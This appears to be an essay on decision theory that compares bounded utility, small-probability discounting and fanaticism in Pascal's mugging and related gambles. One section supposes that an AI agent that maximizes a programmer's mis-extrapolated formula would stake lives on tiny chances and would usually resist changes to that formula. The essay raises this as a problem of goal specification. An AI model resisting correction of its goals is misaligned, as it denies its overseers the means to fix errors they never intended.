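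The argument gives only an upper limit on utility. We can get a lower limit by assigning the long and happy life a utility of 0 and immediate death a utility of −1. If you would never accept certain death to escape a one-in-a-million chance of a worse fate, then no fate has a utility below −1,000,000. People may be less confident that they would always refuse, especially if the worse fate is an extremely long period of torture.

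Lehmann points out that Aumann's argument doesn't exclude infinite utility. If a long and happy life has infinite utility and nothing is better, no prize could tempt anyone to risk it. Lehmann imagines a patient who will die within weeks unless she has an operation, which will either give her a long and happy life or kill her on the table. She might choose the operation however small its chance of success. This violates continuity, but Lehmann doesn't think we can simply call her irrational. Someone could therefore refuse all of Aumann's gambles and still base a decision on a tiny chance of a long life.

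Menger also argued from refusal. In 1934 he claimed that no normal person would risk a fortune on his modified St Petersburg game, and he concluded that utility can't be unbounded. But *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) shows that, in the game he constructed for Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, even the smallest prize is about 6.4 times the player's entire wealth. A player who staked everything would therefore be certain to profit. Many normal people might want to play, and those who refused would probably do so because they doubted they would be paid. Aumann's example avoids this problem because the person who accepts will almost certainly die.

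Even a sincere refusal could come from a poor grasp of large numbers. Yukalov reports arguments that subjective value must stop rising at some point because neurons can fire only so fast. Our moral intuitions are also poorly calibrated to extreme numbers of deaths, an effect known as moral numbing. Yukalov presents these findings as support for a bound on utility, but they also give us a reason to distrust refusals. If 10^10 years of life already feels as good as anything can feel, 10^50 years will feel no better, even to someone who would care about the difference if they could grasp it.

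Yukalov also mentions Martin's 2008 objection that any limit on utility would differ greatly between people and circumstances. This is a problem for anyone who wants to set one limit for everybody, but not for Aumann, whose argument only requires each person to have some limit.

Scope insensitivity means that people's reactions to a quantity change very little as it grows. A commenter on the essay *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* thinks that a bound of any practical size looks like scope insensitivity, and that a bound as large as the numbers in Knuth's arrow notation would make no practical difference. The essay's author expected their own bound to be far above anything they hope humanity will achieve, but not wildly higher.

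We can check this explanation by asking about outcomes that are certain. Someone who is numb to large numbers should care little whether a disaster will kill one billion people or ten billion. If they care a great deal about the difference but would still never give up one certain rescue for a one-in-a-million chance of preventing either disaster, numbness is a poor explanation of their refusal. They may also say that they refused Aumann's gamble because they would almost certainly die, whatever the prize, and that a 99.9999 percent chance of death isn't hard to understand.

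That answer is also a problem for Aumann. A refusal implies a bound on utility only if the person maximizes expected utility. Someone who ignores one-in-a-million chances would refuse the same gambles even if they thought there was no limit to how good outcomes could be.

### Value without a limit

Another commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes a person who values saving a billion people for certain a thousand times as much as saving a million for certain, but gives almost no weight to a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion.

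To say that one guaranteed rescue is a thousand times as valuable as another, the person needs a scale of value that doesn't come from gambles. They can get one by counting every life equally, so that a billion lives are worth a thousand times as much as a million, whatever risks anybody would take to save them. Goodsell doesn't separate value from utility in this way, because he defines an outcome's utility by how much a chance of it adds to the value of a gamble. So for him, whether utility is unbounded is an ethical question.

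If we separate value from utility, value can be unbounded while utility is bounded. Let v be the number of lives an agent saves, and let its utility be v/(v + 1 billion). Saving more people for certain is always better, but a million lives have a utility of about 0.001, a billion have 0.5, and no number reaches 1. The agent would never give up the certain rescue of a billion people for a gamble with less than a 50 percent chance of success. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow this, since they don't require utility to be proportional to the number of lives.

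The agent still needs a reason to let its utility level off while value v keeps rising. Risk aversion isn't enough, because a risk-averse agent whose utility is unbounded, such as the square root of v, is still fanatical.

The agent might say that each additional life matters less once it has saved enough people. But then value levels off along with utility, and there is no longer a gap between them to justify. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* supports this view by introspection. When its author imagines better and better utopias, each improvement seems to bring them closer to an optimum. If the author cared only about the number of paper clips in the universe, adding more could always improve a world substantially.

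The first commenter asked what could make each additional happy life or happy day worth less, apart from our wish to escape Pascal's mugging. The commenter suspected that the sense of an optimum may come from the way people get used to pleasure, and that it may mislead us about how bad things can get. Another worried that someone close to the maximum would care less and less about every new thing until they reached "utility death". The introspective test also depends on how much a person can imagine, so scope insensitivity could affect it just as it affects refusals.

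When only your own life is at stake, your preference not to bet it at such odds may be reason enough to let utility level off. This is less convincing when other people's lives are at stake. Suppose a trillion people are in danger, and you can either save one of them, chosen at random, or take a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving everybody. The gamble makes each person a hundred times as likely to survive, so all of them have reason to want you to take it. An agent with the utility function v/(v + 1 billion) would instead save the one person, which it values about ten times as much as the gamble. It can't justify this by appealing to the interests of the people in danger, and its own dislike of long odds seems a poor reason to overrule them.

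### Goals that somebody wrote down

Yudkowsky worried that an artificial agent would pay the mugger. Such an agent may be applying its formula correctly, in which case any mistake is that of the person who wrote the formula.

Suppose a programmer wants an agent to save lives. She considers rescues of up to a million people, with chances of success as low as one in a million, and always prefers the option that saves more people on average. She therefore sets utility equal to n, the number of people saved. But the formula 10^12 × (1 − e^(−n/10^12)) fits her judgments almost as well, and it never exceeds 10^12. The table shows, for each formula, the chance of saving n people that is as good as saving one person for certain.

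| People saved, n | Chance needed if utility is n | Chance needed under the bounded formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^(−3) | 10^(−3) |
| 1,000,000 | 10^(−6) | 10^(−6) |
| 10^12 | 10^(−12) | 1.6 × 10^(−12) |
| 10^30 | 10^(−30) | 10^(−12) |

The linear and bounded formulas differ by about one part in two million when valuing a million lives, far too little for anyone to detect in their own judgments. But a 10^(−20) chance of saving 10^30 people is worth ten billion lives under the linear formula and a hundred-millionth of a life under the bounded one.

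If the agent lets someone drown for that chance, it is relying on a part of the formula that the programmer never checked. She chose a straight line because it was simple and fitted the cases she had considered, and the agent has extended it to a number of people a trillion trillion times as large as in those cases. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the formula doesn't express what she wanted. She might think about the case and decide that she does want the agent to maximize the expected number of lives saved.

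The example doesn't show that she should have used the bounded formula either. Her judgments about ordinary rescues fit a limit of 10^15 or 10^40 just as well as one of 10^12. To choose a limit, she would have to consider the extreme cases directly, where she may have no clear judgment or may be insensitive to scope.

Maximization makes such errors more serious. If the formula overrates some distant possibilities and underrates others, the agent will pursue the overrated ones, so the errors won't average out. If utility is unbounded, the formula can overrate an outcome by any amount, and a large enough error can determine the agent's choice even when the outcome is extremely improbable.

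In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky criticizes people who think they have found an "Amazingly Simple Utility Function" for a superintelligent machine and don't look for serious objections to it. If you ask someone who has chosen "complexity" as the goal about a mother's love for her children, they reply that the machine will see how complicated that relationship is and encourage it. Yudkowsky objects that such a goal leaves out much of what people care about. This is a different fault from extending a formula too far, but in both, people trust a short formula because it seems right in the few cases they have considered.

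The reader who doubted claims of unbounded utility thought it was wrong to want an AI to "just maximize my utility function", and that wanting others to treat you as having unbounded utility was a mistake of the same order.

### Telling an error from a preference

Suppose an agent has given up a guaranteed good for a 10^(−20) chance of an enormous one. We can check whether it made an error by telling it the correct probabilities, explaining that it will almost certainly get nothing, and seeing whether it would make the same choice again. We can also offer the gamble in a different form, such as a series of small trades.

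| What we find | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The agent changes its mind when it learns the correct probability | It had a false belief, which says little about its utility function |
| It understands the odds and refuses every prize at that probability | Its utility is bounded, or it doesn't maximize expected utility |
| It accepts every small trade but refuses the same exchange in one step | No utility function fits its preferences |
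| It refuses at first, but accepts once it can grasp the size of the prize | Its refusal came from scope insensitivity |
| It understands all this, and chooses the gamble in every form | It really prefers the gamble |

Bostrom's Pascal says his utility is the number of happy days he lives, and he pays the mugger when he sees what follows from this. That is some evidence that he described his preferences correctly. If he regretted paying an hour later, without having learned anything new about the mugger or the odds, that would be evidence that he had described them wrongly.

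A program that maximizes a written formula could pass all these tests even if the formula were badly wrong. It would choose the gamble in every form, and it would usually resist changes to its formula, since they would make things worse by that formula. To find out whether the formula is wrong, we have to ask its author the same questions. If the author understands the gamble and would never have wanted the program to take it, the author wrote the wrong formula, even though the program really does prefer the gamble.

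These tests can't show that a preference is morally right. Someone might calmly choose to let a person drown for a 10^(−20) chance of saving 10^30 others, and still be wrong about how good that outcome would be or what risks we may take with other people's lives. We would need an ethical argument, such as Goodsell's argument from the value of additional lives, to settle whether they are wrong.

Many people would probably accept each small trade, reject the extreme gamble at the end, and still find both judgments compelling after careful thought. Neither a bounded nor an unbounded utility function would then express their preferences faithfully, and they would have to change some of those preferences to adopt either one.

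## What it costs to bound utility or ignore small probabilities

An agent can keep improbable outcomes from determining its choices by bounding its utility or ignoring very small probabilities. Either way it becomes timid, meaning that at some point it refuses to accept a slightly lower probability of success for any gain, however large. Many of the drawbacks of both approaches come from this timidity.

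### Choosing the limit

Suppose the utility of x happy years is u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k), with k equal to 10^8. One certain year then has a utility of about 10^(−8). No life has a utility above 1, so no outcome with a probability below about 10^(−8) can outweigh that year. In Bostrom's example, Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, which has a utility of about 3 × 10^(−11). Pascal believes the mugger with a probability of only 10^(−16), so nothing the mugger promises can have a higher expected utility than keeping the wallet.

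The same agent still accepts very long odds. It would give up the sure year, and almost certainly die at once, for a 1 in 50 million chance of living 100 million years, because 2 × 10^(−8) × 0.632 is about 1.3 × 10^(−8). A larger k makes the agent accept even longer odds, and a smaller k makes it turn down good odds sooner. The last column of the table gives the length of life that the agent would not risk for a 99 percent chance of any longer life.

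| k, in years | Smallest chance that could outweigh one sure year | Life it won't risk at 99 percent odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 100 | 461 years |
| 10^8 | 1 in 10^8 | 4.6 × 10^8 years |
| 10^30 | 1 in 10^30 | 4.6 × 10^30 years |

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, imagines Satan offering Pascal a bet on a biased coin. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth is tortured for fifty years, and then Satan returns with the same offer. If Pascal and his descendants accept all 20 million offers, the chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex, but heads would create a thousand googolplex happy planets. Pascal accepts, and Kosonen notes that he could do so even with a bounded utility function, as long as the bounds were far enough away.

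### Enormous gains at even odds

Beckstead and Thomas show that a limit on utility also distorts choices in which no probability is small. In their example, a fair coin toss leads to either a very long happy life or a little misery.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 happy years | 2 hours of misery |

With k = 10^8, the utility of 10^10 years is within e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44), of the limit, so the additional years in B can't add more than that. If an hour of misery is as bad as an hour of happiness is good, the second hour of misery lowers utility by about 10^(−12), so the agent chooses A. It would still choose A if B added only a nanosecond of misery.

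Raising k to 10^80 reverses this choice, but the agent then accepts odds of nearly 1 in 10^80, and the same problem arises for longer lives. The agent still picks A if we describe it as valuing the further years but being cautious about risk, because its utility function is the same under either description. Such caution seems excessive when the coin is fair.

Every timid agent faces a related problem, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with a raffle. You have a 10 percent chance of drawing a golden ticket, which sets off a machine that saves 1,000 lives. Suppose you could change the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives 99 times out of 100, and 999 lives otherwise. That looks like a clear improvement. The next change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, and so on. After 1,000 changes, you have a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise save nobody.

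If an agent has transitive preferences and prefers the original machine to the final one, it must reject at least one of the changes between them. If the utility of saving n lives is 1 − e^(−n/10^8), the agent rejects the eighth change. It prefers a machine that usually saves ten billion people to one that usually saves a hundred billion, because the second would save 992 people instead of 993 when it fails.

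Kosonen also proves that agents that rank outcomes by total well-being but have bounded utility will sometimes choose a gamble that is better for nobody and worse for some people. One such agent, described earlier, saved one random person out of a trillion when it could have made everybody's chance of survival a hundred times as high.

### How the past changes what to do now

If total utility has a limit, how much good an act does can depend on how much good the world already contains. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that greatly improving the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would be trivial just because things went well in remote galaxies a long time ago.

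Bounding utility can also make an agent's choices depend on people those choices don't affect. Suppose its utility function is v/(v + 1 billion), where v is the number of people saved. If nobody else is saved, the agent gives up the certain rescue of a billion people for a chance of rescuing a hundred billion only if that chance is above 50.5 percent. If a trillion people in another galaxy are already saved, a chance of 1.1 percent is enough. The agent therefore needs to know about the other galaxy before it can decide which rescue to attempt here.

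The exponential function avoids this when the agent knows what happened elsewhere. Adding the same number of happy years to every outcome shrinks all differences in utility by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. But the problem returns if the agent is unsure about the past.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't completely rule out that an earlier generation forged the records to hide a miserable past. Suppose the utopia has a million people, the records describe 3,000 equally happy years, and the exponential function with k = 10^8 applies to the whole society's happy years. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-million chance that the records are forged, in which case the past contained no happy years. If the records are accurate, the past contains 3 billion happy years, and anything people do now has only e^(−30), or about 10^(−13), of the importance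 it would have if they were forged.

The society can choose a policy that gives everyone an extra happy year if the records are accurate, or one that gives a single person an extra year if the records are forged. The second policy has more than ten times the expected utility, so this agent favors a long shot too, even though the numbers of people affected are quite ordinary.

### A limit on how bad things can get

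Muggers can threaten as well as promise, so a full defence also needs a lower limit on utility. Suppose the utility of y years of suffering is −(1 − e^(−y/10^8)). A billion years of suffering for certain then has a utility of about −0.99995. A gamble with a 1 in 10,000 chance of no suffering, and otherwise 10^80 years of it, has an expected utility of −0.9999. The agent therefore prefers the gamble, even though it will almost certainly suffer 10^71 times as long.

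Beckstead and Thomas give a version that involves other people. If a coin lands heads, 10^10 people suffer for a year, and if it lands tails, one person has an enjoyable day. The agent considers it an improvement to raise the number who suffer on heads to 10^80 in exchange for a second enjoyable day on tails. This conflicts with some utilitarians' view that each additional year of suffering matters equally. People who give priority to the worst-off may even think additional suffering within a life becomes more urgent.

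These cases seem even harder to accept than those about happy lives. An agent could limit only the utility of good outcomes, but that would leave it open to threats.

### What the limit prevents

Beckstead and Thomas, who set out most of these costs, also point out that an agent with bounded utility never prefers a gamble to every one of its possible outcomes and doesn't become obsessed with infinite payoffs. They imagine that our descendants have reached the end of technological progress and are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could use their resources to build a utopia or to look for infinite value anyway. If they were fanatical, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search and continue as long as any doubt remained.

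Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that fanaticism would already have this effect on us, because we can't be completely sure that infinite value is out of reach. He thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if the chances of infinite value cancelled out exactly in every choice.

A defender of bounded utility can also attribute some of these drawbacks to scope insensitivity, since nobody can picture the difference between 10^10 and 10^80 happy years. This reply is weaker in the forged records case, where the choice is between a million people and one.

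### Not knowing whether there is a limit

Few people are certain that utility has a limit. Suppose an agent is nearly sure of the bounded function with k = 10^8, but gives one chance in a million to the view that every happy year counts equally. It might average the two:

U(x) = 0.999999 × (1 − e^(−x/10^8)) + 0.000001 × x/10^8.

Both views give a single year a utility of about 10^(−8), but the last term grows without limit. If the agent gives a mugger's promise a probability of 10^(−16), the mugger can now outweigh a sure year by promising a little over 10^22 years. If the agent lowers its credence in the linear view to one in a trillion, the mugger only has to promise a million times as many years.

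Beckstead and Thomas derive this from the economist John Harsanyi's theorem about combining different people's preferences. Suppose the agent and each view it takes seriously rank gambles by expected utility, and the agent always follows these views when they agree. Then the agent's utility function must be a weighted sum of the views' utility functions, with positive weights. If any of those functions is unbounded, so is the sum, unless different views happen to cancel exactly. The weights don't have to match the agent's credences, and the agent doesn't have to know how much is at stake on one view compared with another.

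An agent that is certain utility has a limit can still end up with unbounded utility if it averages over different views of what the limit is. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to the limit being worth 2 years of life, 1/4 to 4 years, 1/8 to 8 years and so on, and the first year is worth about 1 on each view. For a life of x years, each view with a limit below x years then adds about 1 to the average, so the average grows roughly as the base-2 logarithm of x. If the agent instead sets the limit to 1 on every view, the average never exceeds 1, so whether its utility is bounded depends on how it scales the views relative to each other.

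One reply is that the combined function must itself be bounded. The agent acts on this function, so if the agent accepts axioms like Savage's for its own choices, the function must have a bound, whatever the agent believes about value. Kosonen calls bounded utility the orthodox view in decision theory because standard sets of axioms imply it.

An agent that caps the linear view before averaging it with the bounded view must sometimes act against every view it takes seriously. Suppose the cap is 10^12 years, and someone offers to exchange a sure 10^12 years for a 50% chance of 3 × 10^12 years and a 50% chance of 10^12 − 1 years. The exchange is an improvement on both the linear and the bounded view. But the additional years add almost nothing to the capped average, less than the possible loss of one year takes away, so the agent refuses.

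Beckstead and Thomas mention other responses to the problem. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend acting on whichever view you find most probable. This gives a view with one-in-a-million credence no influence, but it also gives none to a view with 49 percent credence if its only rival has 51 percent. Brian Weatherson's position suggests there may be no interesting rules about how preferences should reflect this kind of uncertainty.

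### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however large the possible gain. Bradley Monton named this Nicolausian discounting in 2019. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, he uses the St Petersburg gamble and Pascal's mugging to argue that in some situations, people who maximize expected utility will very likely end up needlessly poor and close to death. Nicholas Smith defends the weaker view that rationality permits us to ignore small probabilities but doesn't require it.

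Kosonen reports several proposals for how small a probability must be before we can ignore it. The naturalist Buffon chose the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people usually ignore. Condorcet chose the difference between the daily risks of death at ages 47 and 37, since nobody worries about it. Monton thinks the threshold may vary from person to person, within reason. If we ignore every result of the St Petersburg gamble with a probability below the threshold, the gamble has a modest value.

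| Proposed by | Threshold | Value of the St Petersburg gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | about 13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | about 17 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | about 50 |

All three thresholds are above the probability that Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger, so he would keep his wallet.

A plain cut-off fails, however, because the result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose the devil offers you a 1/2 chance of ten happy years. Described as a single outcome, the ten years have a probability far above any of these thresholds. But if you toss a coin 60 times during those years, each possible sequence of tosses has a probability below 10^(−18). Every complete outcome that includes the ten years then has a probability below the threshold, so the offer seems worthless.

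The online essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that we can combine neighbouring outcomes before we discount. It applies this to a payoff drawn at random from a continuous range, where each exact amount has probability zero but a small interval around it can exceed the threshold. Kosonen considers treating outcomes with the same utility as one outcome. That handles the coin tosses if you don't care how they land, but not if each sequence makes your life very slightly better or worse. Combining neighbours handles both cases, though the agent needs a rule for where one group ends and the next begins.

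A plain cut-off also makes an agent indifferent between no ticket and a free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize. The agent could use small probabilities to break ties, but *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* points out that this rule still violates dominance in more complicated cases. Ignoring improbable states instead of improbable outcomes leads to circular preferences or other violations of dominance.

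### Tail discounting

Beckstead and Thomas repair the cut-off by applying it to the extremes of a gamble. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. It sets aside the worst and the best outcomes, each up to a total probability of ε, and compares gambles by the expected value of what remains. It considers the outcomes it set aside only to break ties.

Under this rule, the 60 coin tosses make no difference. They split the ten happy years into a vast number of outcomes, but those outcomes still make up the better half of the ranking, and the agent ignores only a tiny part at the top. Tail discounting is an extreme form of Buchak's theory that gives chances below ε infinitesimal weight, so some of the arguments for her theory also support it. It agrees with expected value when probabilities are moderate, so it avoids the strange choice between 10^10 and 10^80 years on the toss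 of a coin.

Ignoring small probabilities causes trouble near the threshold, ε. Suppose ε is 1 in 100,000. A chance slightly below ε of saving 10^80 lives is then no better than a chance slightly above ε of saving one life, however close the two chances are. Yet if value has no upper limit, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize beats any sure good. The agent subtracts 1 in 100,000 from that chance and counts the remaining 1 in a million, so a prize a little over a million times as good as the sure thing is enough.

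It is hard to see why a 1.1 in 100,000 chance should justify giving up everything when a 1 in 100,000 chance justifies almost nothing. Kosonen thinks no threshold rules out all the objectionable long shots and only those, though a vague threshold might make the problem less severe. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the view, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to avoid or to cyclic preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

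### When small chances add up

Kosonen considers exploitation perhaps the most serious problem for all these rules. Suppose an agent uses tail discounting with a threshold of 1 in 10,000. Given a choice between saving one person for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million, it takes the chance. Now suppose there is only a 1 percent probability that it will ever face this choice. In advance, the agent prefers the safe option, because it ignores the gamble's 1 in 100,000 chance of saving a million people but not the safe option's 1 percent chance of saving one.

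The agent therefore wants its later self to choose the safe option, but knows that it won't. It would pay to have the gamble removed, although it could get the same result for free by choosing the safe option when the time comes. A fanatical agent faced a similar trap with its St Petersburg tickets, but that trap needed gambles with infinitely many outcomes, while this one needs only a few outcomes. Kosonen examines whether the agent could escape by sticking to its original plan.

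Small chances can also add up across people. In one of Kosonen's cases, somebody fires into the air at a celebration, which excites everyone for a few seconds. If the crowd numbers 100,000 and the bullet has a 90 percent chance of hitting someone, each person's risk is 9 in a million. Under Buffon's threshold, each person should ignore that risk and welcome the shot, even though it will probably injure one of them.

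In another case, many defence systems could each try to stop an asteroid at a small cost. If a million systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success and all of them try, at least one will almost certainly succeed. But if each operator ignores chances that small, nobody will try. The operators could avoid this by considering what they can achieve together. But then what each one should do would depend on the choices that others face, even if those others are far away and their chances of success are independent.

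The same thing happens within a single long life. Pruss (2022) considers this the biggest objection to ignoring small probabilities, because everyone should assign a non-negligible probability to living forever. He proposes trimming extreme utilities instead of ignoring them. Utilities above a limit T count as T, and those below a limit t count as t. The limits depend on the gamble and on a threshold ε, which he admits is mysterious. He argues that trimming can answer the long-run objection.

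An agent can see why the long run matters by treating many choices as one gamble. If driving without a seat belt adds a 1 in 10 million risk of death to each trip, 50,000 trips add up to a risk of about 1 in 200, well above Buffon's threshold. The agent should wear the belt, but only if it considers all the trips together, and it needs a reason to group its choices this way.

### Ignoring what you know won't happen

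Knowledge-based discounting replaces the threshold with the agent's knowledge. The agent assumes everything it knows, then maximizes expected utility. If Pascal knows that the mugger won't bring him 10^18 happy days, he gives that outcome no weight and keeps his wallet. Frank Hong treats the St Petersburg gamble this way, and Goodsell criticizes his treatment.

Kosonen shows that this agent can also end up paying for nothing. Ticket A wins a great prize if you guess all seven numbers in a lottery, and ticket B wins a modest prize if you guess at least five. Suppose you know that A will lose but don't know that B will. You hold B, and someone will offer to exchange it for A if five of your guesses prove correct. You would then accept, because you would need only two more numbers and would no longer know that A will lose.

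Now, however, you consider A worthless, so you would pay to prevent the offer, even though you could keep B for free by refusing it. Kosonen notes that you might avoid this if anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. You would then have to know that no later evidence will take your knowledge away, which rules out her combination of tickets. Many philosophers also deny that anyone can know in advance that a lottery ticket will lose. If they are right, the rule won't stop every fanatical choice.

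Other defences depend on the quality of the evidence. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that our evidence is usually too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round them down to zero. The agent would then be rounding down because of its evidence, not because it disliked the result of the calculation. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* argues that a rational agent may ignore outlandish possibilities. It distinguishes between a shifty man who promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension and a warlord who promises to release medicine that would save millions of children.

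Both defences apply to the mugger, because his story is outlandish and nobody can estimate to sixteen decimal places how likely he is to be telling the truth. They don't apply to a fair lottery with 10^20 tickets and a prize of utility 10^30, because the buyer knows the odds exactly and only the size of the prize is outlandish. Someone who wouldn't give up a sure gain of utility 100 for one of those tickets still needs a probability threshold or a limit on utility.
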